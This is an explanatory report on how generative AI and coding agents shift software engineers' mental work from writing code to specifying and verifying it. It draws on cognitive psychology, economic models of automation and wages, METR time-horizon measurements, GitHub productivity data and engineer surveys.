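# How generative AI is changing the cognitive skills demanded of software engineers

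## Programming as mental work before and after AI

Software engineering is the work of deciding what a computer program should do, building it, checking it and keeping it running as needs change. For decades people wrote programs by hand, in formal languages whose rules they had to learn. Generative AI (chiefly large language models, which produce text or code from instructions) now writes much of the code. Which mental abilities now matter more or less depends first on what the work required before.

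### Memory, patterns and mental models

Jeremy Osborn, writing in *Communications of the ACM* in August 2026, sums up decades of research on programmers in a passage that IWB Blog's *Will AI eventually replace software developers?* quotes. Developers rely on working memory, long-term recall and complex mental models, and memory both made the work possible and limited it. Working memory is the store in which a person keeps information in mind while using it, and it holds only a handful of items. A small function in the language Python shows how quickly it fills:

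```python
def average_paid(orders):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for order in orders:
        if order["paid"]:
            total += order["amount"]
            count += 1
    return total / count
```

The function takes a shop's list of orders and returns the average amount of the paid ones. A programmer writing it unaided must recall that indentation marks a block of code, that `+=` adds to a running value and that square brackets fetch a field from a record. A reader must keep track of two changing numbers, `total` and `count`, through each pass of the loop. A beginner does this line by line and soon runs out of working memory. An experienced programmer recognizes the whole function as an average with a filter, which leaves most of their working memory free for other questions.

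Psychologists call such a unit a chunk. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed that chess masters remembered positions from real games far better than weaker players did, but had little advantage when the pieces were placed at random. McKeithen and colleagues ran a similar test in 1981, showing beginner, intermediate and expert programmers a short program in its proper order or with its lines shuffled. Experts recalled much more of the proper program, but their lead disappeared when the lines were shuffled. Their advantage came from knowing familiar patterns, since a larger memory would have helped with the shuffled lines too. Relying on patterns also has a drawback. Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich found in 1984 that when a program broke the usual conventions, advanced programmers did little better than novices at filling in a missing line.

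To predict what a change will do, a programmer needs a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works. Recognising a pattern is not enough. Suppose the shop has no paid orders yet. `count` stays at zero, so the last line divides by zero and the program stops with an error. Someone with a good model of the whole system foresees this and knows which page of the shop will fail.

Cognitive load theory, which grew out of research on teaching, separates the effort inherent in a problem (intrinsic load) from the effort that tools or presentation add (extraneous load). Osborn counts recalling syntax and boilerplate, the routine code that many programs repeat, as extraneous load, and infers from the theory that AI frees working memory for reasoning. In the passages IWB Blog quotes, Osborn also expects mental models to weaken in developers who hand over too much of their thinking. Psychologists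 call handing a mental task to an outside aid cognitive offloading. Programmers often did this before AI, using manuals and search engines.

Programming draws on language more than its mathematical reputation suggests. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) cites a 2020 study in which aptitude for learning languages predicted adults' performance in Python better than mathematical skill did. Older work it cites found similar results for computing grades. The evidence from brain imaging is mixed. A 2014 experiment found activity in language regions during programming, but later findings contradicted it. General reasoning also matters. Among 282 undergraduates, certain cognitive skills correlated with scores on a computer-science test.

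### Ability, skill, knowledge and task

People who argue about what AI devalues often confuse abilities, skills, knowledge and tasks. An ability is a fairly stable capacity of a person, such as verbal reasoning. A skill is something a person has learned to do well through practice, such as debugging. Knowledge is what a person knows, such as the rules of Python or a shop's refund policy. A task is a piece of work with a result, such as writing the function above.

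When AI takes over a task, the skill behind it does not necessarily lose value, because one skill usually serves several tasks. A programmer who never writes another loop still has to know how loops work to read code that contains them.

The term cognitive skill straddles the first two of these categories. It means a mental ability that people use at work, such as problem solving, critical thinking, working memory or judgement, however much of it they owe to practice. The shop function gives a case of the ones that matter most in software:

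- Verification is establishing that code does what it should, by reading, testing or proof. Running the function on an empty list would expose the fault.
- Domain expertise is knowledge of the problem, as distinct from knowledge of programming. Somebody has to know whether a refunded order still counts as paid.
- Judgement is choosing well among options when no test or rule settles the answer. With no paid orders, the function could return zero, return an empty value or stop with an error, and each would suit some shop.
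- Metacognition is awareness and control of one's own thinking, including knowing what one does not understand. A programmer exercises it on noticing, say, an unexamined assumption that every amount is in the same currency.

An AI model will write this function from a one-sentence request. The request probably will not mention empty lists, but the code will still do something when given one, whether or not a person decided what it should do.

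### From code completion to agents

People have long wanted to program in ordinary language. Thorgeirsson and colleagues recall that COBOL, a business language from around 1960, was intended to be an English-language system for people who were not professional programmers. Turning loose conversational instructions into working code became practical only with large language models, and the tools built on them have gone through three generations.

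Code completion came first. GitHub Copilot, previewed in 2021, suggested the next line or function as the programmer typed. Programmers had less to remember, but they still composed the program and accepted or rejected each suggestion. Chat followed, especially after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Programmers described the code they wanted, read the reply and copied it into an editor. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own engineering, dates this stage at the company to 2023–2025. Describing what they wanted in words became part of the job, though programmers still fitted the pieces of code together and ran them.

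Coding agents removed much of that handwork. A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, edits code, runs commands and works through many steps from one instruction. Anthropic released Claude Code, the agent built on its model Claude, as a research preview in February 2025. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers. The agent tried one setting after another, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. Agents can now also delegate hours of work to other agents.

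People use agents in two different ways. In vibe coding, a term that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025, a person builds software by prompting an AI without reading the code it writes. In agentic engineering, a person supervises the agents, reviews their work and is responsible for the result. Thorgeirsson and colleagues note that some writers use "vibe coding" more loosely, for any programming with AI.

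These differences limit what we can conclude from older research. In experiments with code completion, for example, people still wrote the programs themselves, so the findings on speed or learning may not hold for someone who delegates an afternoon's work to AI and reads the result.

### How much code AI writes, and how long a task it can finish

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. It is conservative, since the tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have given a higher figure, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

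These shares vary greatly depending on what is counted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI already wrote 90% of the company's code, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was true for a minority of teams and that the company-wide average for merged lines was closer to 50%. An individual's share can be higher than any team's. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code by hand for more than two months.

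Anthropic sells the tool and has unusually early access to it, so its share is a poor guide to the share at a bank or a hospital. Evidence on wider use is more limited but suggests growth. Anthropic found in a usage study that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for hosting software, had more than doubled since late 2025. GitHub recorded roughly one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, according to Anthropic.

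The length of task that AI can finish has a standard measure, the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task duration, in human expert time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. Evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve for the chance of success:

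p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The horizon describes how difficult the task is, not how long the AI runs.

When Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. About a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks, and METR then found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what its tasks could measure. Anthropic cites these results and estimates that the horizon doubles roughly every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon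 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doublings also do not all represent the same advance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30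 minutes to 5 hours.

Performance on ordinary work is lower. OpenAI stated in *Research acceleration* (2026) in September that its agents, under human direction, could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in OpenAI's November figures, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. That would put the 50% horizon on such work, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, at a few hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses a stricter bar of 80% success. At that bar, a benchmark-based estimate puts the horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes on real work inside OpenAI.

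Naam's ratio probably exaggerates the gap, since the benchmark figure is reconstructed from another index and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible, but the direction is hard to dispute. Training by trial and reward works best where a computer can check the answer, as Newsroom America explains, and much of an engineer's work has no such check.

### Four ways to measure demand for a skill

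"Demand" for a cognitive skill can mean that people use it at work, that it predicts success, that employers ask for it, or that employers hire and pay for it. Studies of software engineers use all four meanings, and demand for a skill can rise in one sense while falling in another.

Researchers study how engineers work through surveys, observation and AI tool logs. Logs record what a person delegated but not what they thought about before or afterwards. Surveys often rely on people's own estimates, which can be too high. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic, which ran the poll, believes the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate it. The time people spend on a task is also a poor guide to its value, since they may spend hours on it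 only because their tools do it badly.

To learn which skills predict success at vibe coding, Thorgeirsson and colleagues tested 100 students and then scored the small graphical applications they built. The quality of the applications correlated with achievement in computer science at r = 0.39 and with writing skill at r = 0.29, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The larger correlation accounts for about 15% of the variation in quality. A correlation cannot prove that teaching a skill would improve the work. It also cannot reveal an essential skill that everyone in the sample already has, and a short exercise cannot show who would maintain a large system well for five years.

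Job advertisements are useful for tracking change because there are millions of them and they are dated. However, they describe what employers hope to find, and they are often copied from older advertisements. Employers may also leave out indispensable skills because they take them for granted. A fashionable tool can appear in many advertisements before employers know what they will use it for.

Hiring and pay are the hardest signals of employer demand to dismiss, because they cost employers the most. But payroll records list job titles, ages and wages, so researchers have to infer the skills behind them. Employment also changes with interest rates and the state of the industry. Wages depend on how scarce a skill is as well as how useful it is, so if most engineers can check AI-written code competently, checking may become the main part of the job without raising salaries.

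## Why automating code-writing can raise or lower the value of other skills

When a machine takes over part of a job, pay for the rest can rise or fall. In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States spent much of their time on routine record-keeping that computers later took over. By 2018, the typical hourly wage of bookkeeping and accounting clerks, adjusted for inflation, had risen from $13.07 to $18.17, while that of stock and inventory clerks had fallen from $14.30 to $12.43. Employment moved the opposite way, falling from 1.62 million to 1.11 million for accounting clerks and rising from about 540,000 to 1.48 million for inventory clerks. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) traces the difference to the tasks that remained for each group of clerks.

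### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. In the model that David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published in 2003, computers take over routine tasks, those that follow rules explicit enough to program, and people keep the rest. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later modeled how automation affects pay. Workers who did the automated task lose their share of the income from it, which pushes their wages down. But production also becomes cheaper, output grows, and employers need more of the tasks that people still do. Automation can also create new tasks, such as reviewing code written by an AI agent. The net effect can be higher or lower wages.

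This model does not explain why the two groups of clerks fared so differently, since computers could do much of both groups' work. Autor and Thompson add the expertise that each task requires, and assume that a worker must be able to do every task left in the job. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept problem-solving that requires specialised training, so fewer people qualified for the job and wages rose. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks and kept counting, weighing and stocking, so more people could do the job and wages fell.

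The same pattern held across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. Autor and Thompson rated the expertise in each task by how rare and specialised the words in its official description were. When an occupation lost expert tasks, its relative wage tended to fall and its employment to rise. Losing inexpert tasks had the reverse effect. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with occupations that lost tasks overall tending to shrink.

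How AI affects a software engineer's pay depends largely on whether writing code was the part of the job that required the most expertise. For someone who designs payment systems, coding was probably the easier part, so automating it leaves work that fewer people can do and could raise that engineer's pay. Pay could fall for an engineer whose main skill was turning other people's detailed designs into code, because AI lets people do that work who could not have done it before.

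These data come from an earlier kind of automation that predates generative AI. The assumption that a job is a fixed bundle of tasks is also less reliable in software. A company can assign decisions to a product manager and checking to a senior engineer, which leaves a person who only wrote code with no expert tasks.

### Complements, substitutes and the elasticity between them

A skill complements AI if its value rises when AI gets better or cheaper, and substitutes for AI if its value falls because AI supplies the same thing. Recalling Python syntax is a substitute. Judgement is harder to classify, because its value depends on how well plentiful code can make up for scarce judgement. A shop unsure how to treat refunded orders might build three versions of its sales report and keep the one its managers use. The extra code would then have replaced some judgement. But the shop might instead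 end up with three conflicting reports and need someone to decide which is right.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily one input to production can replace another. If the price of judgement rises by 1% relative to the price of code, σ is the percentage by which firms reduce the amount of judgement they use per unit of code. Below 1, the inputs replace each other poorly. A standard way to write it down combines code C and judgement J into output Y:

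Y = [αC^ρ + (1−α)J^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much code counts. Suppose each input earns what one more unit of it adds to output. The price of judgement relative to code is then proportional to (C/J)^(1/σ). Multiplying by the relative quantity, J/C, gives the ratio of their incomes:

income of judgement / income of code ∝ (C/J)^((1−σ)/σ)

If C rises eightfold while J stays fixed, the effect on the ratio of judgement's income to code's depends on σ. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the ratio is multiplied by 8. At σ = 1 the ratio stays the same. At σ = 2 the exponent is −1/2, and the ratio falls to about 0.35 of its old level. If the two inputs began with equal shares of income, judgement ends with 89% at σ = 0.5 and 26% at σ = 2.

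Income from judgement can rise even as its share of total income falls. With equal weights at σ = 2, output grows to 3.7 times its old level, so judgement's 26% share is worth 1.9 times its previous income, provided the price of software holds up. The price of a unit of code falls by about a third at σ = 2 and by 95% at σ = 0.5. In this model, the people certain to lose are those who have only code-writing to sell, and their losses are largest when judgement gains most.

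The calculation depends heavily on J being fixed. If many more people learn to judge software well, or if AI also begins to supply judgement, C/J rises less and the gain at σ = 0.5 is smaller.

### How much of the job was coding

A cruder calculation uses only the share of an engineer's time spent coding, s. If AI made coding instant and everything else took as long as before, the job would take 1 − s of its former time, so the engineer would work 1/(1 − s) times as fast. *Today was a Good Day* (Meyer, Barr and colleagues, 2019) summarises earlier research that put coding at 9% to 61% of developers' time. At those shares, instant coding would make engineers between 1.10 and 2.56 times as fast.

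The range is so wide mainly because definitions of coding differ. Microsoft developers surveyed for *Time Warp* (2025) reported spending about 11% of the week on coding, 12% on meetings and communication, 9% on debugging and 5% on reviewing code. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares that 11% with a JetBrains survey in which coding took more than 60% of the time because it included debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

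Recordings of developers at their screens suggest that they spend much of their keyboard time understanding code. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) describes 740 sessions in which 18 developers spent 70% of their time understanding code and 5% editing it. A larger field study of 78 professionals at two Chinese companies found that they spent 58% of their time on understanding. In the 740 sessions, a tool that removed only the editing would have made the work 1.05 times as fast, while one that also removed the need to understand the code would have made it four times as fast. The gain from AI therefore depends far more on how far it can safely remove the need to understand code than on how fast it writes code.

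### Deciding, executing and delivering

The same arithmetic supports a well-known argument in software engineering. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, divided the difficulty of software into essence and accident. The essence is the design, a set of interlocking concepts that must be exactly right. In the shop, it includes what counts as a paid order and how refunds, taxes and stock affect one another. The accidents are difficulties of expressing the design for a machine, such as awkward languages and slow computers. Most of the big past gains in productivity came from removing accidents. Brooks thought high-level languages, which let programmers work with ideas closer to the problem, had raised productivity at least fivefold.

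Brooks calculated the time a task takes by multiplying each component's frequency by its duration and adding the results. To raise productivity tenfold by removing accidents alone, accidents would have to take up more than nine-tenths of all effort, and Brooks doubted that they did. AI was already among the proposed remedies in 1986, but Brooks expected little from it because he thought the hard part was "deciding what to say, not saying it". Clients usually do not know what they want, and Brooks argued that they cannot completely specify a modern product until they have tried some versions of it. Even a perfect proof of correctness would establish only that a program met its specification.

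The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) update the argument in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* with their decide-execute-deliver model. Deciding means framing the problem, specifying what to build and planning. Executing means designing and implementing it. Delivering means testing, verifying, integrating and maintaining it, and being accountable for the result. Engineers move back and forth between these kinds of work rather than doing them in sequence. All three depend on understanding the code, the business and its surroundings.

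Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has shrunk the middle layer, but that the outer two, deciding and delivering, will remain substantial even as models improve. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use it to do so, so that decision no longer gives anyone an advantage and higher-level decisions become the valuable ones. Delivering will remain substantial because law and social norms can keep people accountable regardless of what machines can do.

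Brooks counted design as essence, along with specification and testing, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it in the layer that AI has compressed. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about what agents now do, AI has already reduced work that Brooks thought no tool could remove. AI may also help indirectly with deciding what to build. Brooks recommended quick prototypes because clients learn what they want by trying something, and agents make prototypes much easier to produce.

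The claim that decisions move upward is hard to test, because any decision AI takes over can afterwards be counted as one that had stopped mattering. Others expect AI to take over deciding and checking as well, in which case the model would fail for both skills.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on where the gains appear. It tracks the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at successive stages of production as they adopted three generations of AI tools. Developers write lines of code in files and record changes to those files as commits. They group commits into pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes after review. Merged code becomes part of the project's repository, and developers periodically publish a numbered release.

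Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. A comparison within the same year would have been unreliable, because many apparent non-adopters were probably using AI privately. They then measured each developer's output relative to that developer's earlier average and compared the two results. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The agents in the middle column work while the developer watches, and those in the last column work alone and return a finished proposal.

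| Weekly output | Code completion (2022) | Supervised agents (2025) | Autonomous agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated |

With supervised agents, developers produced more than eight times as many lines of code but only 20% more releases. For all generations of tools combined, lines of code rose more than 17-fold and releases rose 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor mistakenly pair the 30% with the eightfold rise.

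To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of output from the stage below and human effort at that stage. If output from below is multiplied by G and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[θG^ρ + (1−θ)]^(1/ρ)

with ρ defined as before. Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output grows when the output below it grows by 1%, for small changes. Their best fit to the code-completion results is θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25, which makes code and human effort strong complements. Starting from the 228% rise in lines and applying the formula five times gives 9% more releases, close to the 10% they measured. With these values, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by no more than 59%.

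The same formula is less accurate for agents. Given a 741% increase in lines of code, it again predicts about 9% more releases, less than half the measured increase, and it is further off for files, commits and pull requests. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help at later stages, so the bottleneck moves as the tools improve.

With an elasticity of 0.25, the earlier formula for incomes implies that an eightfold rise in code would multiply judgement's relative income by 512. The estimate is too rough to use directly in that formula. It rests on two parameters fitted to five points and held constant across every stage, and its human input includes everything people do at a stage, not only judgement.

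The gap between lines of code and releases could have several other causes. One is that agents tend to write wordier code. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organisation that went from about four million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected fifteen million a month, and could not work out what the increase was worth. But wordier code cannot explain the whole gap, because commits more than doubled with supervised agents while releases rose by only a fifth.

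The figures for lines and releases also cover different groups of developers. Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had published one in the 11 weeks before adoption. That left 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code users in the commit analysis. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, so some of the decline could come from the change in who is counted. The decline also appears within groups of developers with similar earlier activity, which weakens this objection but doesn't fully answer it.

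Release counts are also an imperfect measure, because a team that publishes every month may put twice as much into each release without changing the count. The effect on releases built up slowly, and the study followed agent users only through 2025. The effect also varied greatly between tools. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. This variation may reflect differences between the people who chose each tool as much as differences between the tools.

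The study's main strength is that the effects on coding look real. Subscribing to GitHub Pro, a paid plan with no AI features, had no lasting effect on commits. After developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, commits showed a lasting rise of 23%, far below the 109% for supervised agents. The data don't show how anyone spent their time, so the human bottleneck is an inference from the shape of the decline.

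Evidence from inside companies points more directly to review as the bottleneck. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) reports that, in a Faros AI study of more than 10,000 developers, greater use of AI went with 98% more merged pull requests and a 91% increase in the time spent reviewing them. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 Google survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals that associated AI adoption with faster delivery but less stable software. These are correlations, and Faros has a commercial interest because it sells software for measuring engineering teams, but the results are what one would expect if code were arriving faster than people could check it. The evidence that something after code-writing limits output is fairly strong, but the evidence that the limit is judgement, rather than coordination, release schedules or a lack of customers,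 is weaker.

### When cheaper software means more engineers

Employers may want more engineers even if each one produces much more. Whether they do depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If engineers become g times as productive and the price of software falls in proportion, customers buy g^ε times as much software. Each unit takes 1/g as much labour, so total demand for labour is multiplied by g^(ε−1).

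Suppose engineers' productivity doubles and the price of software halves as a result. If the price elasticity of demand for software (ε) is 1.5, customers buy 2.8 times as much software, and demand for engineers' work rises by 41%. If ε is 0.5, customers buy only 1.4 times as much, and demand for engineers' work falls by 29%. If ε is exactly 1, demand for their work does not change.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that demand for software is highly elastic. They contrast it with farming, where machines cut employment because people can eat only so much. The amount of software has grown a millionfold, and programming has gone from almost no jobs around 1950 to millions today. Because they also think that AI substitutes poorly for engineers, they expect more software to mean more work for engineers. People often call this Jevons' paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley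 Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use.

The two main arguments that engineers will remain in demand are in tension. If coding takes little of engineers' time, automating it cannot replace much of their work, but it also cannot make software much cheaper and so creates little new demand. With a price elasticity of demand for software (ε) of 1.5 and engineers' time as the only cost, instant coding would raise demand for engineers by 5% if coding had taken 9% of their time, and by 60% if it had taken 61%. Demand should grow most where coding was most of the cost, as in small tools for a single office.

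Brooks observed that in 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer would pay another $250,000 for a payroll program tailored to the company. By the 1980s computers cost $50,000, and buyers adapted their payroll procedures to a standard package instead. Cheap code could make tailored software affordable again, but customers might then build it themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) examines that possibility and notes that the studies it draws on do not directly measure whether customers cancel subscriptions after building replacements. Narayanan and Kapoor bet that most such work will stay with people who have engineering judgement. They point out that COBOL, FORTRAN and the database language SQL all raised the hope of programming without professionals, and that it never came true.

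So far, the evidence on consumer software supports the pessimistic view of demand. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, did not rise. During 2025, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. This may be because the new apps are poor or because people have no more attention to give, but the data don't show which.

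Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies are different because they can turn manual processes into software without competing for anyone's leisure time. That is plausible, but the study leaves out software that companies buy or build for internal use, so it cannot test the claim where most of the growth is supposed to happen.

Demand for engineers could also fail to grow if software companies kept the savings as profit instead of cutting prices, or if AI did most of the extra work. A skill can gain value while the number of jobs that use it falls. Autor and Thompson attribute the decline in accounting clerks to a shortage of people with the expertise to do the work that remained, but acknowledge that the clerks may instead have become so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

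## Where engineers' mental effort now goes

When AI writes the code, an engineer still has to think about how to explain the task and whether the result is correct. Researchers who study working engineers mostly agree that effort has moved from writing code to directing the AI and checking its output. Whether engineers now think less in total is unclear, because the studies have mainly counted activities or asked people for their impressions, which measure mental effort only indirectly.

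### Arguments about recall, reasoning and design

In *AI Didn't Make Programming Easier. It Just Made It Differently Difficult*, Osborn argues that the hard part of programming has moved from recall to judgement. AI assistants serve as an external memory, so a programmer who has forgotten how to sort a shop's orders by date can ask for the code. But the code may run and still be wrong. If the shop stores its dates as text, for example, a plain sort can put 10 January ahead of 9 January. To notice this, someone has to know how the shop stores dates.

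Osborn goes further and argues, without taking measurements, that developers cannot hand over architectural reasoning, long-term maintenance or predicting what a change will affect. The studies Osborn cites do support the claim about recall. Barke, James and Polikarpova observed that programmers using GitHub Copilot handed over boilerplate and half-remembered syntax, then put more effort into validating the generated code. Shihab and colleagues found that students changed existing programs much faster with Copilot, though many said they did not fully understand why its suggestions worked. Neither finding shows that AI cannot do the reasoning too. Osborn lists debugging among the tasks that still depend on human mental models, but Anthropic's agent traced an obscure crash to its cause with little help, so developers may already be able to hand over some debugging.

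Mary Shaw, Michael Hilton and George Fairbanks of Carnegie Mellon University make a similar case for design in a 2026 column in *IEEE Software*, which IWB Blog's *ai tools makes design skills more important than ever* (2025) quoted before publication. They argue that reading, critiquing and repairing someone else's code now matters more than writing code from scratch. A developer who uses AI has to specify what they want, check whether the code does it, judge the code's quality, fix its defects and decide whether the specification matched what they intended. That last step is needed because, as Brooks argued, proving code correct only shows that it meets its specification.

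The column is also an argument, and it gives no counts to support its claim that generated code is often poor and often defective. It was written by October 2025, before the agents of 2026. Better models would reduce the need for repairs more than they would help a developer who had asked for the wrong thing.

Even if both arguments are right about where effort goes, they don't show whether total mental effort rises or falls. In its review of earlier work, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) notes that developers report less mental load from recalling syntax, but that evaluating code they did not write may add load, especially for experienced programmers.

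### What engineers report

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first survey had 158 eligible participants and the second had 101, of whom 95 answered both. Participants lived in 28 countries, though 41% of those in the first survey lived in New Zealand. GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT were the most popular tools, so the results mostly describe code completion and chat.

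Vella and Blincoe asked people whether they spent more or less time on six tasks when they used AI. The table gives the average ratings of the 88 engineers whose answers they could compare. A rating of 1 means much less time, 3 means about the same and 5 means much more.

| Task | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Refactoring | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| Designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
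| Debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |

In the full second survey, 82% of engineers reported spending less time writing code and 2% reported spending more. The changes between the surveys are small for all six tasks, and none is statistically significant alone. Vella and Blincoe grouped designing, writing and refactoring as creation, and reviewing, testing and debugging as verification. The gap between the two groups' averages grew from 0.26 to 0.53 points, a statistically significant increase.

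This has been called a shift from creation to verification, but the average rating for verification was still only 2.92 in April 2025, just below "about the same". On average, the engineers reported writing much less than they would without AI and checking about as much, so checking made up a larger share of their remaining work.

The six tasks may also miss work that AI creates. Vella and Blincoe use the engineers' written answers to propose a new category, supervisory engineering work, which covers directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. One participant asked an assistant to track the width of a component on a web page and got code that failed. The request succeeded once the participant specified which mechanism to use and when to measure. Rewording a request like that takes knowledge and thought, but few people would record it as designing or writing code. Supervisory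 work is a plausible guess about where the saved time has gone, but nobody in the study logged hours, so some of that time could equally have gone into building more software.

In the same surveys, engineers rated AI's effect on cognitive load, the mental effort needed to complete development tasks, and on flow, the ability to work without interruption. On a scale where 3 means no change and higher is better, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 3.60 for cognitive load and from 3.54 to 3.36 for flow, but neither fall was statistically significant. Both averages stayed above 3, so engineers still thought on balance that AI had lightened their mental load and improved their flow. Their rating of AI's effect on the speed and usefulness of feedback rose significantly.

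Vella and Blincoe nevertheless describe a paradox in which developers' experience of their work gets worse while 84% report higher productivity in both surveys. Their best evidence is that the share of engineers who rated at least one of the three aspects as worse with AI rose from 14% to 27%, mostly because of flow. Participants described prompting, waiting and evaluating as a series of interruptions, and one spent less time "in the zone" because of frequent switching. Some engineers therefore probably do have a problem with flow, but a single low rating was enough for a person to be counted in the 14% or 27%. The surveys also left out anyone who had given up on AI, so the overall results are probably too favourable.

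A later survey, *The Illusion of Relief* (Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues, 2026), questioned 44 practitioners in nine organisations between October 2025 and January 2026. Three-quarters used generative AI daily, but the results do not separate completion, chat and agents. About 86% said that their development process had improved, and 55% estimated that they saved at least four hours a week.

Respondents also reported new demands. About a third found prompting difficult and time-consuming, 36% said that excessive rounds of revision required more review or control, and 64% reported invented facts in AI output. One respondent described a cycle of reviewing, prompting again and evaluating that could take more effort than traditional development. On a seven-point scale, respondents rated AI's effect on productivity at 6.1 and on the quality of delivered software at 5.2. Many expected to do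 more defining and reviewing and less coding in the future.

The relief may still be real, since someone who reports saving four hours may already have subtracted the time spent prompting and checking. Dasanayake and colleagues say they cannot tell whether overall workload rose or fell, because the questionnaire did not measure it. The survey supports the narrower conclusion that engineers who feel more productive still notice new kinds of work.

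### Why Copilot users appeared to code more

One large study of GitHub Copilot seems to contradict this. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) found that access to the code-completion tool shifted developers' work towards coding and away from project management.

GitHub gave free Copilot access to maintainers of popular open-source projects based on a secret ranking. Developers could not aim for the cutoff, so those just above and just below it should have been alike except in their access. Hoffmann and colleagues compared these groups using public GitHub activity between July 2022 and July 2024. Access raised coding's share of recorded activity by 5.4 percentage points, or 12.4% of its earlier level, and lowered project management's share by 10 points, or 24.9%.

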